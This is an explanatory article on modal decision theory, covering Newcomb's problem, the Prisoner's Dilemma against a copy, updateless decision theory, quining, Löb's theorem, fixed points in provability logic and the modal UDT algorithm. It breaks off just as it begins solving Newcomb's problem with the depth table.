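# Modal decision theory and the assumption that an agent can reason about its own source code

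## Predicted choices and agents written as programs

Modal decision theory is a branch of decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. It treats the decision-maker as a computer program that chooses by looking for mathematical proofs about what follows from each of its possible actions. "Modal" refers to modal logic, the logic of words like "necessarily" and, in this case, "provably". Contributors to the web forum LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, developed much of the theory from 2009 to the mid-2010s. They wanted an exact account of choices that somebody else has already predicted, or that a copy of the decision-maker is making at the same moment. Their account makes the strong assumption that the agent has an exact copy of its own source code and can reason about it.

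### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, traces the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who presented it in 1969.

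| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either column, and causal decision theory (CDT) accepts this as a reason to two-box. CDT evaluates an act by what it would cause, and nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability *q*, CDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing at 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth more for every *q*.

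Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever way the agent chooses. Then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000. EDT therefore favors one-boxing when *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

The obvious objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Weirich sets out the defenders' reply that the problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality, and that an agent who takes only the opaque box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both. This argument also applies if the predictor is infallible. A causal theorist can even agree that a sensible person who expects to meet the predictor should try to become disposed to one-box, while holding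 that the act of one-boxing is a mistake.

EDT has problems too, because an act can be evidence of something without causing it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a blackmail example. A trading program has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict what the program will do. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The letter explains this rule. Given the letter, paying means that there is no scandal and refusing means that there is one, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, and when there is none, the agent gets the letter only because it will pay.

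### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the other standard example, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Steven Kuhn's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), has the feature that defines the game: each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent is "cooperating" (C) and confessing is "defecting" (D). With the numbers that Soares and Fallenstein use, and with the row player's payoff first:

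| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Play D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

If the other player is an exact, deterministic copy of the agent in the same position, a CDT agent still defects. The two players are out of contact, so the agent assigns the same probability *p* to the copy cooperating whichever choice it considers, and calculates that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. Many decision theorists endorse this reasoning. Others object that it gives weight to outcomes that cannot occur, because the copies will make the same choice. They argue that the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, so cooperating is better.

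Soares and Fallenstein side with the objectors. They add that the copy need not be perfect. If the opponent matches the agent's move nine times in ten, cooperating brings 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. They also note that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the copying would turn itself into a cooperator, since two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. The agent therefore gives different answers before and after the copying, though its preferences are the same. The dispute is thus about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

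Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives a third answer. Dai (2009) introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm S that has received an input X and must return an output. If S returned Y rather than Z, every program that runs S on X, wherever it is, would receive Y, and so would any program that runs a differently written equivalent of S. This applies to the copy in the other cell and to a predictor who forecasts by working through the agent's algorithm. An agent that considers all these effects when choosing cooperates with its copy and one-boxes.

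UDT is also "updateless", meaning that the agent picks the policy that looks best in advance and sticks to it, even after seeing evidence that would make another act look better. This separates UDT from EDT in the blackmail story. A policy of paying loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, about $100.2 million on average. A policy of refusing loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases, or $0.6 million on average, so UDT refuses.

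To compare outputs, an agent in Dai's theory must know what would follow from each. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for this, but did not explain how it works. McAllister formalizes the theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, where the intuition is a function that someone has to specify. In modal decision theory, the agent instead uses proofs to determine what follows from each output.

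### An agent inside a program

The setting became concrete with Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent is a deterministic program A, which returns an action. The situation is another program, U (for "universe"), which calls A and returns the payoff. Newcomb's problem takes a few lines, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def U():
    forecast = A()
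    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The first call to A is the predictor and the second is the decision. For the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, U would again call A twice, once for each player, and look up the pair of outputs in the payoff table. U is a fixed computation with no inputs and one answer, and A is part of it.

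A cannot choose by running U and seeing what happens. The first line of U runs A, which runs U again, so no call ever returns. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note the same infinite regress when two players each try to simulate the other.

A simpler method is to replace every `A()` in U with 1 and run the result, then do the same with 2 and keep the better action. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked what a more complex method would add. For the listing above, it would add very little. But the simpler method fails when U contains the agent in a different form. Suppose that the predictor runs A2, a program that is written differently from A but always returns the same value. Replacing `A()` leaves A2 unchanged, so the agent either faces the regress again or relies on a forecast that it wrongly treats as independent of its choice. An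 agent that can prove that A and A2 always return the same value will recognize the connection.

So A reasons about U without running it. Suppose A() = 1. A is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls return 1. The forecast is then 1, the opaque box holds the million, and U returns 1,000,000. This proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". The same steps prove "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". Both proofs are short because they don't require analysing how A chooses. Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of such statements, up to a maximum length, and then takes the action with the largest proven payoff.

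### How a program can hold its own code

To reason about U, which contains A, the agent needs the text of A, and A is the program doing the reasoning. It may seem that a program containing its own text must contain a copy of that copy, and so on without end. It need not. This Python program, three lines long, ends up with its complete text in the variable `me`:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nact(me)'
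me = t % t
act(me)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, which Python writes as `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template itself. The `\n` marks a line break, and `%%` becomes a single `%` when Python fills in the template. The result matches the three lines above exactly. The regress never starts because the template has a gap where the next copy would have to go. The program only needs to be about twice as long as its template. The last line, `act(me)`, stands for any use of the text, such as searching for proofs about it. The code for `act` would have to appear in both the program and the template.

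A program can be written to use its own source code, a technique programmers call quining, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, proved in 1938, states that for any computable procedure that takes a program text and some data, there is a program that behaves on that data exactly as the procedure would if given the program's own text. A description of an agent can therefore include the line "let *me* be my own source code."

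In *Machine Self-Reference*, John Case uses a robot to illustrate how a program can hold its own text. The robot has a transparent front, and it stands before a mirror and copies the mechanism it sees there onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot need not contain a smaller robot. Case calls the result complete but "low level" self-knowledge. A program that holds its own text has access to every instruction it will follow, but it has not yet determined what those instructions will produce.

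### Proofs about programs

Working out a program's output from its text takes reasoning, and the theory needs a definite standard for that reasoning. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and carries over from each number to the next. A formal proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule of logic. A machine can check such a list line by line without interpreting the statements.

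Statements in PA are only about numbers, but numbers can stand for texts. A computer file, for example, is a string of zeros and ones that can be read as a single number. Kurt Gödel used a coding of this kind in 1931, and the number that stands for a text is called its Gödel number. Under such a coding, "program A halts and returns 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic. So does "there is a proof in PA of such-and-such", because proofs are texts too. PA can therefore express facts about A, about U and about what PA itself can prove. The agents that Barasz and colleagues describe are themselves formulas of arithmetic, and an agent's "source code" is its formula's Gödel number. The diagonal lemma lets formulas refer to their own Gödel numbers, just as programs can contain their own text.

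This setup assumes that A knows its own code, through quining, and that it has the complete and correct code of U, so it has nothing to learn from experience. A must also know that the A inside U is itself. It can establish this by comparison when U contains the very same text, but it needs a proof when U contains only an equivalent program. Updateless decision theory itself requires less. McAllister observes that the agent need only know enough about the programs to form probabilities. Newer versions do assume some of this knowledge, though. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) restates a close relative of UDT without the logic, as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that earns the most, and it still begins from a computable representation of the environment.

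### Options that the agent will not take

An agent that knows its own code could in principle deduce what it is going to do, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it did something else. A is deterministic, and if it returns 1, then "A() = 1" is a theorem of PA, because one can turn the record of any finished computation into a proof of its result. That record is longer than the computation, so A cannot produce it before choosing, but a shorter proof might exist.

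Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), illustrate the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. The game is a function from button presses to results, and he looks for the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is one more fact about that world, and she has no function to feed inputs into. Nesov, in *Controlling constant programs* (2010), makes the same point about code. A control problem normally has variables to set, but U has none, and its output is already determined.

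The older theories, EDT and CDT, do not help much here. EDT uses probabilities conditional on A() = 2, which are undefined if the agent is certain that A() = 1, because calculating them requires dividing by zero. CDT evaluates an action by supposing that it changes while its causes stay the same, but the output of A follows from the text of A much as 4 follows from 2 + 2.

An agent that relies only on true statements can also choose badly. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. In an example from a commenter under Slepnev's post, U returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent is given the two statements "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have from action 1.

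Slepnev's agent accepts only statements that it can prove. As long as PA is consistent, this prevents the agent from finding its other options impossible before it chooses, even though they are impossible. Suppose the agent is going to take action 1, but its search could derive a contradiction from "A() = 2". Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that action 2 leads to a better outcome than any other action. It would then take action 2, and PA would have refuted a true statement. This argument does not show that what the agent proves about its other options is sensible.

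The construction is also circular, because A's action depends on what PA can prove about A, which in turn depends on what A does. Quining guarantees that such a program exists, but working out what it does requires provability logic, especially a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

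## Provability logic, Löb's theorem and fixed points

Provability logic describes what PA can prove about its own proofs, and we can use it to work out what a self-referring program does without running it. For example, two programs, H and N, might each have access to their own source code through quining and search through all proofs in PA, shortest first, with no time limit. H returns 1 if it finds a proof that H returns 1. N returns 1 if it finds a proof that N never returns 1.

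Reading the code of H doesn't settle whether H finds a proof and returns 1, or searches forever because no proof exists. N seems closer to a paradox, since a proof that N never returns 1 would cause N to return 1. In fact, H returns 1 and N runs forever. PA can prove that H returns 1, but it can't prove that N runs forever.

### The box and its rules

□φ (read "box φ") means that PA proves φ. In arithmetic, this is the statement that some number codes a proof in PA of the sentence with φ's Gödel number. Since □φ is itself a sentence about numbers, it can go inside another box, and □□φ means that PA proves that PA proves φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ for a fixed truth. The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if". So ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

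Logicians call the logic of this box GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives these axioms and rules:

| Axiom or rule | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| All tautologies of ordinary logic | Statements such as "p or not p" are theorems. |
| From φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ | The usual rule for "if … then". |
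| Necessitation: from φ, infer □φ | If φ is a theorem, so is the statement that φ is provable. |
| Distribution: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | If PA proves both "if φ then ψ" and φ, it proves ψ. |
| Löb's axiom: □(□φ → φ) → □φ | If PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it proves φ. |

Distribution holds because anyone with the two proofs can join them and add ψ as a last line. A further principle, □φ → □□φ (if PA proves φ, PA also proves that it does), follows from the table. Proving it directly for PA is laborious because it means carrying out the argument for necessitation within PA. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimate the proof's length at about a dozen pages.

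Necessitation applies only to theorems. GL does not have φ → □φ as an axiom, because it would mean that PA proves every truth. GL also lacks the converse, □φ → φ, even though every instance of it is true, since PA proves only true statements about the natural numbers. Löb's theorem explains why GL can't include this formula.

GL is useful because it proves exactly those general laws about provability that PA can prove and that boxes, letters and connectives can express. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that if PA proves all those sentences, GL proves the formula. *A primer on provability logic*, which introduces the subject for work on updateless decision theory, points out that nobody therefore needs to memorize GL's axioms, because one can argue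 about what PA proves instead. But GL does not prove every truth about provability, since there are some, such as ¬□⊥, that PA cannot prove.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Does PA prove them? Program H gives an example. Let p be the statement that H returns 1. H returns 1 exactly if PA proves that it does, and PA can establish this much from the code, so PA proves p ↔ □p. Löb answered Henkin three years later with a more general result:

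**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

The proof adapts Curry's paradox, an argument that seems to prove any claim. The example in the lecture notes is the claim that Santa Claus is real. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, Santa is real". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first half, so Santa is real. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa is real, which is what S states. So S is true, and therefore Santa is real.

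Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it has no formula for "true". It does have one for "provable", and Löb's proof uses that. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S for which this holds.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), by distribution.
4. □S → (□□S → □φ), by distribution again.
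5. □S → □□S, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable.
6. □S → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. S, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □S, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 7. Without it, the argument establishes no more than "if S is provable, then φ is provable".

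For program H, PA proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem PA proves p, the statement that H returns 1. H's search eventually finds a proof of p, and H returns 1. H therefore cannot search forever, although that outcome looked just as coherent. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), he explains that the theorem keeps appearing in the institute's papers because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

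GL lacks the axiom □φ → φ because PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. If GL had this axiom for every φ, then □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem. Necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom would then give □⊥. From □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥ we could derive ⊥, so the logic would be inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

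This limit extends to every claim of unprovability. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so a proof that PA does *not* prove some φ would prove that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that an unlimited search for a PA proof will fail, even when it will. This matters for modal UDT, the main modal decision theory, because its agent takes a default action when its searches fail.

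It also explains program N. If N found a proof that it never returns 1, it would return 1, and PA would have proved something false. PA proves only truths, so N runs forever. This argument is correct, but PA can't reproduce it, because the argument assumes that PA proves only truths.

### Equations with one solution

Both programs satisfy an equation in which a statement appears on both sides. For H it is p ↔ □p. For N, with p as the statement that N returns 1, it is p ↔ □¬p. Logicians call a formula *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p in it is inside a box, as on the right-hand side of both equations. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p. The formula ¬p is not, and neither is "p and □p", because its first p is outside the box. An agent with a modalized description reasons about its own output without running itself to get it.

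Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975. Suppose that F(p) is modalized in p. Then:

- *Existence.* There is a formula B that doesn't contain p, and contains no letters that F(p) lacks, such that GL proves B ↔ F(B).
- *Uniqueness.* If GL also proves C ↔ F(C), then GL proves B ↔ C.

B is the *fixed point* of F. Uniqueness here means uniqueness up to equivalence, since "B and ⊤" solves the equation whenever B does.

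| Equation | Modalized in p? | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | yes | ⊤ (true) |
| p ↔ ¬□p | yes | ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) |
| p ↔ □¬p | yes | □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) |
| p ↔ ¬p | no | none |
| p ↔ p | no | every sentence |

The second equation describes the sentence Gödel used in 1931, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. The theorem shows that this sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA, a statement with no self-reference. The equation p ↔ ¬p has the form of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and no sentence can satisfy it. A program written to satisfy it by running itself and returning the opposite result would run forever. The equation p ↔ ¬□p is not contradictory, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

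The same trouble arises in games between programs. Barasz and colleagues discuss an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge in which each player's strategy depends directly on the other's output. There were often several consistent pairs of outputs, or none, so the approach did not provide an algorithm for choosing.

Uniqueness comes from Löb's theorem. Suppose that p and p′ both solve the equation, and let E be the statement p ↔ p′. If PA proves E, then replacing p with p′ inside a box does not change whether the boxed statement is provable. Since p occurs in F(p) only inside boxes, F(p) and F(p′) then have the same truth value, and therefore so do p and p′. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

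For a theory of agents, uniqueness is the more important half of the theorem. Quining and the diagonal lemma already guarantee that a program or sentence with a given self-description exists, but two programs with the same description could still behave differently if the equation had several solutions. Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness also holds for sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same modalized equation, it also proves that they are equivalent. "Agent A returns 1" is such a sentence, so its truth value depends only on the equation and not on the programming language, the Gödel numbering or other details of the code.

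The theorem also covers systems of several equations, and Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* shows how to solve them one letter at a time. Decision problems need this because they have at least one statement for each action and each outcome. The theorem still applies when the universe program runs the agent directly, as in Newcomb's problem, if the agent's description puts every statement about the universe inside a box. Substituting the universe's description into the agent's then leaves every statement about the agent inside a box too.

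### The depth table

The solution to an equation with no letters other than p can be worked out in a small table. The table has one row for each *depth* 0, 1, 2 and so on, and these rules fill it in:

- ⊥ is false at every depth, and "not", "if … then" and the other connectives work as usual within a row.
- At depth 0, every boxed formula is true, even □⊥.
- At depth n, □φ is true if φ is true at all smaller depths, and false otherwise.

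For p ↔ ¬□p, the table begins as follows. The last column, for comparison, is the proposed solution.

| Depth | □p | p, which equals ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |

At depth 0, □p is true by rule, so ¬□p is false and the equation makes p false. At every later depth, □p is false because p is false at depth 0, so p is true. The columns for p and ¬□⊥ agree in every row, and GL proves that two formulas without letters are equivalent whenever their columns agree.

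The method requires the formula to be modalized, so that the value of p in each row depends only on earlier rows and the table can be filled in from the top without any choices. With p ↔ ¬p, the value of p at depth 0 would depend on itself, and even the first row could not be completed.

Once a boxed formula is false, it stays false at all greater depths, so each box can change only once. If no box changes from one row to the next, no later row changes either. An equation with n boxes therefore settles by depth n at the latest, and no rows beyond that are needed. The example has one box and settles at depth 1.

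The value that persists is the formula's actual truth value in the natural numbers. Let □ⁿ⊥ be ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. By the rules above, □ⁿ⊥ is true at depths smaller than n and false from depth n on. By the normal form theorem, which Boolos (2010) states in *On GL*, every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of the formulas □ⁿ⊥ using ordinary connectives. Each □ⁿ⊥ with at least one box is actually false, because PA proves only truths. At a large enough depth, all those that occur in the combination are false in the table too, so the combination has its actual truth value there.

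The other two modalized equations are p ↔ □p and p ↔ □¬p. In the first, □p is true at depth 0, so p is true there, which makes □p true at depth 1, and so on for every later depth. In the second, p is true at depth 0, which makes □¬p, and therefore p, false at every later depth. The persistent value is false, so N never returns 1.

### What the small depths stand for

A formula can be evaluated at depth 0, where PA proves a contradiction, even though PA is consistent. PA can't prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore has models, which are structures in which all of its axioms hold. Each of these models contains the ordinary numbers and also infinitely large ones, one of which meets the arithmetical definition of a code for a proof of ⊥, although no actual proof corresponds to it. Every sentence counts as provable in these models, so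 every box is true at depth 0.

Barasz and colleagues define a sequence of increasingly strong systems, starting with PA itself as PA+0. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, written ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which can be written ¬□□⊥, and so on. Depth n corresponds to models in which PA+n is inconsistent and every earlier system in the sequence is consistent.

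PA can't rule out these models, so anything PA proves also holds in them. The table therefore shows which system is strong enough to prove a letterless formula. PA proves the formula if it is true at every depth, and PA+n proves it if it is true at depth n and all greater depths. The solution to p ↔ ¬□p is false at depth 0 and true at all greater depths, so it is true, unprovable in PA and provable in PA+1. Any true letterless formula is true at every depth from some point on, so some PA+n proves it.

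The same □ can also express provability in the stronger systems. PA with φ as an extra axiom proves ψ exactly when PA alone proves "if φ then ψ". So "PA+φ proves ψ" is written □(φ → ψ), and "PA+1 proves ψ" is written □(¬□⊥ → ψ).

A simple case shows why the extra axiom matters. Suppose one program always returns 2, and a second program searches for a PA proof that the first returns 1. The search will fail, since PA proves that the first program returns 2, so it could prove that the program returns 1 only if PA were inconsistent. "The search fails" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA+1 can prove but PA can't. In the table, □¬□⊥ is true at depth 0 and false afterwards, while □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) is true everywhere. Barasz and colleagues use this difference in PrudentBot, an agent that searches for proofs about its opponent in both PA and PA+1.

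Each system in the tower proves the consistency of the ones below it but, by the second incompleteness theorem, not its own. The same is true of the system that combines all the PA+n. The lecture notes use set theory to show how to keep adding consistency axioms beyond the finite stages. At every stage where a program can still list the axioms, the resulting theory can't prove its own consistency.

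### Letting a computer settle it

No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it, but a program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a large part of the significance of Solovay's theorem, because it means that a decidable logic covers an interesting fragment of an undecidable theory. Deciding theoremhood in GL is still hard in general. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

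Most questions about particular modal agents don't require this much computation. Once the agent and its situation are fixed, no letters remain open, and a system of equations with n boxes needs at most n + 1 rows of the depth table. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program, written by two of them, that works out what modal agents do against each other.

The method doesn't extend to statements about all agents of some kind, such as "every opponent that cooperates with me also cooperates with itself", because those need quantifiers, which GL lacks. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that once quantifiers are added, no program can list all the general laws of provability, so no set of axioms like GL's can capture them.

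The table also describes agents that search for proofs without limit. If such an agent acts when there is *no* proof, for example by taking a default action, a program can't implement it by searching, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends. A runnable version has to stop at some maximum proof length, and it needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

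## The modal decision theory and its answer to Newcomb's problem

An agent that takes a default action when no proof exists must be able to tell that its search has failed. In December 2011, Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* described an agent that uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. To learn whether PA proves a statement, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a proof of it would stop.

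Slepnev developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev's 2010 agent stopped searching for proofs at a maximum length, but nothing in the universe program determines what that length should be. An agent with an oracle needs no limit. For each action, it finds a payoff that provably follows from the action, then takes the action with the highest payoff. Another instruction, the chicken rule, protects it from misleading proofs. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

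No real computer can act as a halting oracle, but in the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev asks what the correct decision is, however much reasoning it takes to find, and isn't trying to design a practical program.

### From oracles to formulas

The agent asks the oracle only about provability, so a formula can describe the agent just as well as a program can. A LessWrong contributor rewrote the oracle agent as formulas of arithmetic in February 2012. Slepnev moved to provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014). The Alignment Forum dates that post to August 2017, but readers were already discussing a follow-up to it on 5 November 2014. According to Slepnev's slides, the oracle programs, the arithmetic formulas and the modal formulas are equivalent. The modal version has the advantage that a computer can work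 out what the agent does.

The slides begin with an offer of chocolate. Let a be the statement that the agent says yes, and u the statement that it gets chocolate. The agent says yes exactly if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

a ↔ □(a → u)

What the agent does depends on who gets chocolate. Slepnev's 2014 post solves the equation for four cases:

| Who gets chocolate | u | Solution for a | Result |
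|---|---|---|---|
| Those who say yes | a | ⊤ | The agent says yes and gets chocolate. |
| Those who say no | ¬a | □⊥, which is false | The agent says no and gets chocolate. |
| Everyone | ⊤ | ⊤ | The agent says yes and gets chocolate. |
| No one | ⊥ | □⊥, which is false | The agent says no and gets nothing. |

In the second case, the statement inside the box is a → ¬a, which is equivalent to ¬a. The equation becomes a ↔ □¬a, which also describes program N, the program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it doesn't return 1. The fourth case leads to the same equation. The agent gets chocolate in every case where any agent can.

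Slepnev calls this kind of dependence "logical causality". Whether u is true can depend on whether a is true, and the agent can use proofs to find out how, even though facts about the natural numbers don't cause one another in the ordinary sense. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 does not make 2 + 2 = 4 true.

### Universes, decision problems and decision theories

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, proposed general definitions in a comment on Slepnev's post and developed them further that same month. They use four kinds of list:

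- A *modal universe* has one formula for each possible outcome, stating that the outcome occurs. The formulas contain no letters.
- An *agent* has one formula for each available action, stating that the agent takes it. These formulas contain no letters either.
- A *decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas P₁, …, Pₙ contain letters a₁, …, aₘ that stand for the actions.
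- A *decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe. Its formulas T₁, …, Tₘ contain letters u₁, …, uₙ that stand for the outcomes, and every one of these letters must be inside a box.

GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true, so that the agent takes one action and gets one outcome. The outcomes are listed from best to worst, and outcomes that the agent values equally count as a single outcome.

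Only the decision theory's formulas must have every letter inside a box. A letter outside a box corresponds to running a program and using its result, while a letter inside a box corresponds to looking for a proof about the program. The universe may therefore run the agent, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does, but the agent may only look for proofs about the universe.

If the agent could also run the universe, the regress would return, and the equations could have no solution or more than one. Suppose the universe gives an agent chocolate exactly when it says yes. An agent that says yes exactly when it gets no chocolate would then have the equation a ↔ ¬a, which has no solution. An agent that says yes exactly when it gets chocolate would have a ↔ a, which doesn't determine what it does.

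The boxes rule out both failures. To apply a decision theory T to a problem P, replace each outcome letter in T with P's formula for that outcome. The only letters left stand for actions, and all of them are inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem then supplies an agent A, and putting A into the slot in P gives a universe U. *On notation for modal UDT* writes the two conditions side by side, here with T for the decision theory:

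A ↔ T(U)
U ↔ P(A)

Each line abbreviates a list of equivalences, one for each action or outcome, and GL proves all of them. Any other pair that satisfies both lines is provably equivalent to this one. Every decision theory therefore takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome in every decision problem.

The result also applies to programs that consult an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2014), Fallenstein's tutorial on Slepnev's post, starts from the agent's code and derives an equation that PA can prove about the agent's output. Solving the equation in GL gives a formula without letters. Because the solution is unique, PA proves that this formula is true if and only if the program takes the action in question.

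### The modal UDT algorithm

Modal UDT is the decision theory that follows this procedure:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome":
            take this action and stop
take the default action
```

The agent takes the first action that passes a check. Slepnev's version collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then picks the pair with the best outcome. The two versions make the same choice if they break ties in the same way and have the same default action. Modal UDT needs only one proof, whereas the oracle agent needs a provable payoff for every action.

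With two actions, a single letter can describe the choice: a means that the agent takes the first action, and ¬a that it takes the second. Suppose that there are also only two outcomes, a good one, u, and a bad one, ¬u, and that the second action is the default. Writing ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the algorithm becomes:

a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (¬□(¬a → u) ∧ □(a → ¬u))

The agent takes the first action if PA proves that this action leads to the good outcome. It also takes the first action if PA proves that the first action leads to the bad outcome and does not prove that the second leads to the good one. Otherwise it takes the second action, either because a check for that action succeeds or by default. With more outcomes, the formula gets longer in the same way, and every sentence letter stays inside a box.

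### One-boxing, row by row

The universe program for Newcomb's problem can list its four outcomes from best to worst:

```
def U():
    forecast = A()
    choice = A()
    if forecast == 1 and choice == 2: return 1001000
    if forecast == 1 and choice == 1: return 1000000
    if forecast == 2 and choice == 2: return 1000
    if forecast == 2 and choice == 1: return 0
```

Let a mean that the agent one-boxes. The predictor runs the agent, so the forecast and the choice both become the same letter:

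| Outcome | Formula from the code | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | a ∧ ¬a | ⊥ |
| $1,000,000 | a ∧ a | a |
| $1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬a | ¬a |
| $0 | ¬a ∧ a | ⊥ |

The best and worst outcomes are impossible, but the agent still checks for the best one first. If it considers one-boxing before two-boxing, its first three checks are:

1. Does PA prove that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000? This is □(a → ⊥), or □¬a. If so, one-box.
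2. Does PA prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000? This is □(¬a → ⊥), or □a. If so, two-box.
3. Does PA prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000? This is □(a → a). If so, one-box.

The third check always succeeds, because a → a is a tautology. The agent therefore never reaches the remaining five checks or its default action. It one-boxes if the first check succeeds or the second fails:

a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a

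The depth table solves this equation:

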